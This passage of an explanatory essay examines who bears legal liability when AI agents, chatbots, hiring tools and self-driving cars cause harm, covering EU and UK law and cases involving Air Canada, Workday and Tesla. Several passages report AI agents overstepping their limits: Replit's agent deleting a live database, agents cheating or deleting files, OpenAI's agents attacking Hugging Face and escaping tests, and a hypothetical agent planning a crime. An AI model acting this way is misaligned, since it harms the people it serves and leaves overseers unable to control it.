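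If the same agent wiped a firm's customer database, the firm would get nothing under the Directive. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. The Directive therefore wouldn't have helped Jason Lemkin when Replit's agent deleted a live business database. It also excludes purely financial losses, so neither the shop nor a customer wrongly denied a refund by the agent could use it.

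A developer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge. This defence suits AI particularly well, and would protect a company from liability for a new kind of failure. It is much weaker for cheating or deleting files, since public tests now measure how often agents do these things. Knowledge gained after launch also counts while the manufacturer still controls the product, so a developer can't rely on its ignorance at launch if researchers published the problem a month later.

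The AI Act lets a deployer delete its logs after six months unless another rule requires it to keep them longer. Under the Directive, an injured person has three years to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and normally no more than ten years after the product reached the market. The logs may therefore be gone by the time they sue, and a court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has.

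Each EU country has to write the Directive into its own law, and not all have done so. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria had consulted on a new product liability act but that its government had not yet put a bill to parliament. A directive does not by itself let people sue private companies, so Austrians will generally have to rely on the older law in the meantime.

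### The directive that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission made a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, to cover what product liability leaves out. It dealt with fault-based claims, including those against deployers. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. Judges could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after governments and the European Parliament failed to agree on it.

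Someone whose job application was unfairly rejected by an AI system therefore has to rely on national law and on EU rules about discrimination and data. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about these gaps and the case for trying again. Jahangir mentions recent incidents in which agents caused harm during testing, before any company had sold them. One example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face can't claim under the Product Liability Directive because it is a company, and a developer in OpenAI's position could also argue that it had never put the product on the market.

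It is uncertain whether the liability rules will return. Members of the European Parliament are split over bringing them back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which nobody would call innovative. The comparison works for harm that product law already covers, but less well for an unfair rejection, where the product does not visibly fail and the applicant may never learn that anything went wrong.

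### A car without a legal driver

Britain has gone further than the EU on automated vehicles. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's role and assigns most of it to a company.

Under the Act, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road. A company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, becomes the *authorised self-driving entity* and is responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes the *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge can't be convicted of an offence arising from how it drives, such as speeding or going through a red light. They still have to insure the car and make sure children wear seat belts. For cars with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on similar duties.

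When the car needs a person to drive, it issues a *transition demand*, which gives the user-in-charge time to take over. Once that time runs out, the user is legally the driver again, but the car must still be able to cope safely if they don't respond. This is fairer than the rules for autopilots that Elish criticised, because the manufacturer has to plan for a person who has stopped paying attention. However, someone who has been reading for an hour may respond in time and still misjudge traffic they haven't been watching.

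The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, because Uber's car was a test vehicle that needed someone to watch it. But it would make it harder to market a car that needs a safety driver as "self-driving". Under the Act, the company answers for the car's driving only if no one needs to watch it, and otherwise the person remains the driver.

If an authorised car speeds, nobody is convicted of speeding, but the regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. The company commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and the penalty is heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. An individual whom the company has named can also be prosecuted.

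Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates the victim of an accident that an insured automated car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer and the manufacturer, which can afford the dispute, argue about those questions later.

Parliament passed the 2024 Act in May of that year, but most of it depends on regulations that ministers still have to make. The government aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, and has brought forward a permit scheme for pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026. Whatever a manufacturer calls its software, the person driving the car remains the driver in law until the car is authorised.

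### A chatbot, a hiring tool and a car

Courts elsewhere have had to divide responsibility without such a statute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim by Jake Moffatt, who had needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt to book at full price and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website said that passengers couldn't claim the discount after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay.

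Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline had also failed to explain why a customer should have trusted one page of the site more than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which is carelessly giving someone false information on which they reasonably rely. Courts do award compensation for financial losses caused this way. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

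Such a tribunal doesn't set a binding precedent, but other courts have reasoned similarly. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the liability of the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring tools and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, within an hour of his application. Workday argued that it couldn't be liable under laws that apply to employers because its customers make the hiring decisions.

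In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let Mobley's case against Workday continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A company that supplied a spreadsheet would not be an agent, because the spreadsheet doesn't take part in the decision. The ruling is consistent with the rule that software can't be an agent, because it treats the company as the agent.

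In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. The rulings are preliminary, and Mobley still has to prove that the software discriminated. But the reasoning already matters to developers, because the more of a decision their product makes, the easier it is to argue that they share their customers' legal duties.

*Benavides v. Tesla* is a rare case in which a jury assigned each party a percentage of the responsibility. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran past the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed only McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding part of the system. The victims'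 lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' losses | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% of it | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | about $243 million |

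McGee had settled separately. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the sums could still change.

As in Tempe, the driver in Florida had looked away from the road while a company's software was driving or helping to drive, and both companies knew that drivers do this. Only the driver came before a court in Arizona, but in Florida the victims could sue the company without waiting for a prosecutor. Although the jury thought the driver was mostly at fault, it held the company liable for far more than its share of the losses.

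The Product Liability Directive, by contrast, doesn't let a manufacturer reduce what it owes a victim because a third party was also at fault. If a court applied that rule to the same facts and sums, and found the car defective, Tesla would owe the full $129 million in compensation and could then seek McGee's share from him. The victims wouldn't bear the risk that the driver couldn't pay. However, the Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the Florida award.

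In each case, the company argued that a person should have caught the problem. Air Canada pointed to its other web page, Google to its users' common sense, Workday to its customers' recruiters, and Tesla to the driver. The argument partly worked for Tesla, whose customer had agreed to watch the road, but failed for Air Canada and Google, whose customers had only asked a question.

### Making developers pay

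Workday and Tesla sold finished products for a particular use. A company that develops a general model is further from the harm, and its customers may use the model to build thousands of different agents. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain in the law on AI agents, especially for these developers. Weil (2026) also wants the law to change in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, so that AI companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

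The best argument for holding developers liable is that they are better placed to prevent the harm. An analysis on Lawfare points out that developers choose the training data, the design and the safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety across all their customers through the price. A shop that uses a model can't retrain it if it tends to cheat. If ten thousand shops each lose £90 a year to the same fault, no shop has a reason to sue, but the developer could fix the fault once for all of them.

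But a developer often can't see or control how a customer sets up an agent. The jacket refund came from a three-word instruction and an unlimited payment account, and a different model might well have paid it too. If the developer had to cover such losses regardless of fault, the shop would have less reason to set a limit. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for all AI harms, although it accepts that people are drawn to it because proving a fault inside a neural network looks so hard. Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, a negligence standard for companies that develop and release general models. That standard can treat a careless release differently from a careful one, but it leaves the victim of a careful release uncompensated.

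*Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that courts assess the relationship between the person and the agent using five factors they already know: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and departure from the assigned task. In the jacket case, most of these factors favour holding the shop liable, because it had authorised refunds and could have foreseen a customer asking for one too late. If the agent had instead hacked the customer's bank to reclaim an old payment, it would have departed so far from its task that the developer would be the more natural defendant. But a list of factors doesn't establish how a court should weigh them, so the parties would find it hard to predict the result or insure against it.

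California has taken a narrower step. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that somebody else was at fault. Srinivasan (2026) points out that this leaves open who pays when agents from several developers work together without a person having combined them. Lawmakers could make each developer liable for the whole harm, divide liability by fault, or presume that the developer of the agent that directed the others is mainly responsible. The last option would give victims an obvious first defendant but could discourage companies from building agents that direct others.

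Liability appeals to American politicians partly because it avoids new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits to keep AI safe, while experts doubt that existing law covers agents that go beyond their instructions. A policy that relies on lawsuits needs a law that lets victims win them. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators from both parties who want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

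### Pomeranians and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have looked for such a law in medieval England, where people lived among animals that could hurt them but couldn't be held liable. They propose classifying an AI system by how dangerous it is and how much control a responsible person has over it. The examples in the table come from an interview with Weinstock in the Harvard Gazette, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

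| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Someone controls it | *Pomeranian*: Air Canada's chatbot | *Pit bull*: a military AI system |
| Nobody controls it | *Fox*: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | *Wolf*: an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

Dog owners pay for the harm their dogs do, whether the dog is a Pomeranian or a pit bull, but pit bulls need closer regulation. Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that medieval communities mostly tolerated foxes and killed wolves. Weinstock expects some AI systems to become like wolves when agents create other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody can trace an action to the person who started it. Others will be more like strays, still running after everyone has forgotten their purpose.

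The proposal is most useful in suggesting what to do before anyone gets hurt. A bank's website could refuse any agent without a "collar" that identifies its owner, and an online shop could let unidentified agents browse but not buy. This would give owners a reason to identify their agents, even if no court ever caught an unidentified one.

The main objection is that wolves have no makers, whereas a person or company builds every AI system or starts the process that builds it. A developer that lost control of a pit bull could claim that it had become a wolf, so the most careless companies would have the best excuse. Farrar describes the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but everyone knew whose agents carried it out. The proposal could borrow a rule from Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which someone who loses an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes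 the keeper. The same rule for AI would leave OpenAI liable for agents that escaped its tests, and would reserve the wolf category for systems whose makers nobody can find.

### Suing the agent itself

Some scholars propose making an AI system a legal person when it has no traceable owner. No country has done this for AI, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). A legal person needn't be conscious or even alive. Corporations own property and lose lawsuits, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017.

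In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI system could have a duty to pay for damage without having a right to vote. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is nobody to sue. When a ship's owner is distant or hidden, maritime law has long let a court arrest the ship and sell it if nobody comes forward to pay. A court could similarly seize the agent's money or order someone to shut down its software.

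Deciding what to sue is also a problem, because one model can run as thousands of copies that each last a few minutes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a kind of corporation that would make the work of many short-lived AI systems count as the acts of one lasting entity. The A-corp's name would stay on a contract after the copy that negotiated it had stopped running.

The strongest objection, raised in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), is that people could protect themselves by hiding behind the new entities as "synthetic fronts". The shop's owner might register the refund agent as a company with £10 in its account, so customers who sued it could recover only £10. A law could prevent this by requiring every such entity to hold enough money or insurance, but it could just as well require the shop to insure its agent, which would compensate the customers without creating a new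 person.

In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan calls legal personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, temples and rivers have all acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have nobody in that position. Arresting a ship also works by reaching a person. The court holds the ship, without treating it as guilty, until someone comes forward, and the owner has a reason to do so because the ship is valuable.

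Legal personhood therefore adds least when there is already a developer or deployer to sue, as there has been in nearly every case so far. If an agent has no owner, the power to seize its money would be useful, but a legislature could give courts that power without deciding whether the agent is a legal person.

### What a payment doesn't settle

Air Canada's payment covered the difference between two fares, but the airline offered no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal never learned why it had given the wrong answer. This is a gap in moral accountability, one of the four responsibility gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, and compensation doesn't close it. The AI Act will help with some decisions by giving people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in them. That right could apply to a refusal of credit, but not to a refusal of a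 refund.

When a company settles with a victim's family, the public may never learn what went wrong. Uber settled privately with Elaine Herzberg's relatives, so no civil trial examined its decisions about staffing and braking. The details are public only because the NTSB investigated. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for similar inspectors, who will look for the causes of incidents without assigning blame. There is no equivalent for most AI agents that handle money, benefits or job applications.

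The party that pays may not be the one that deserves blame. Juries award punitive damages to express anger, but the company's shareholders pay them, and the people who made the decisions may have left. Criminal law deals with individuals more directly, and usually requires a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who gives an agent a lawful goal. The agent plans a crime to reach that goal and hires people online to carry out small, innocent-looking parts. The user didn't intend the crime, the hired workers didn't know about it, and the agent has no mind that the law recognises.

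Krook would punish anyone who knowingly bypasses an agent's safeguards, which fits ordinary notions of blame. Krook would also hold users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Strict liability would produce convictions, but some of the people convicted would have done nothing that most people consider wrong. A court could thereby turn a responsibility gap into a moral crumple zone.

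The prospect of paying damages encourages companies to prevent harm, but unevenly. Few people will sue over £90, so a company may save money by leaving a fault that costs each customer a small amount unfixed. A company also can't pay more than it owns. If an AI agent could cause $1 trillion in damage and its developer is worth $100 billion, the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer no reason to care about the other $900 billion.
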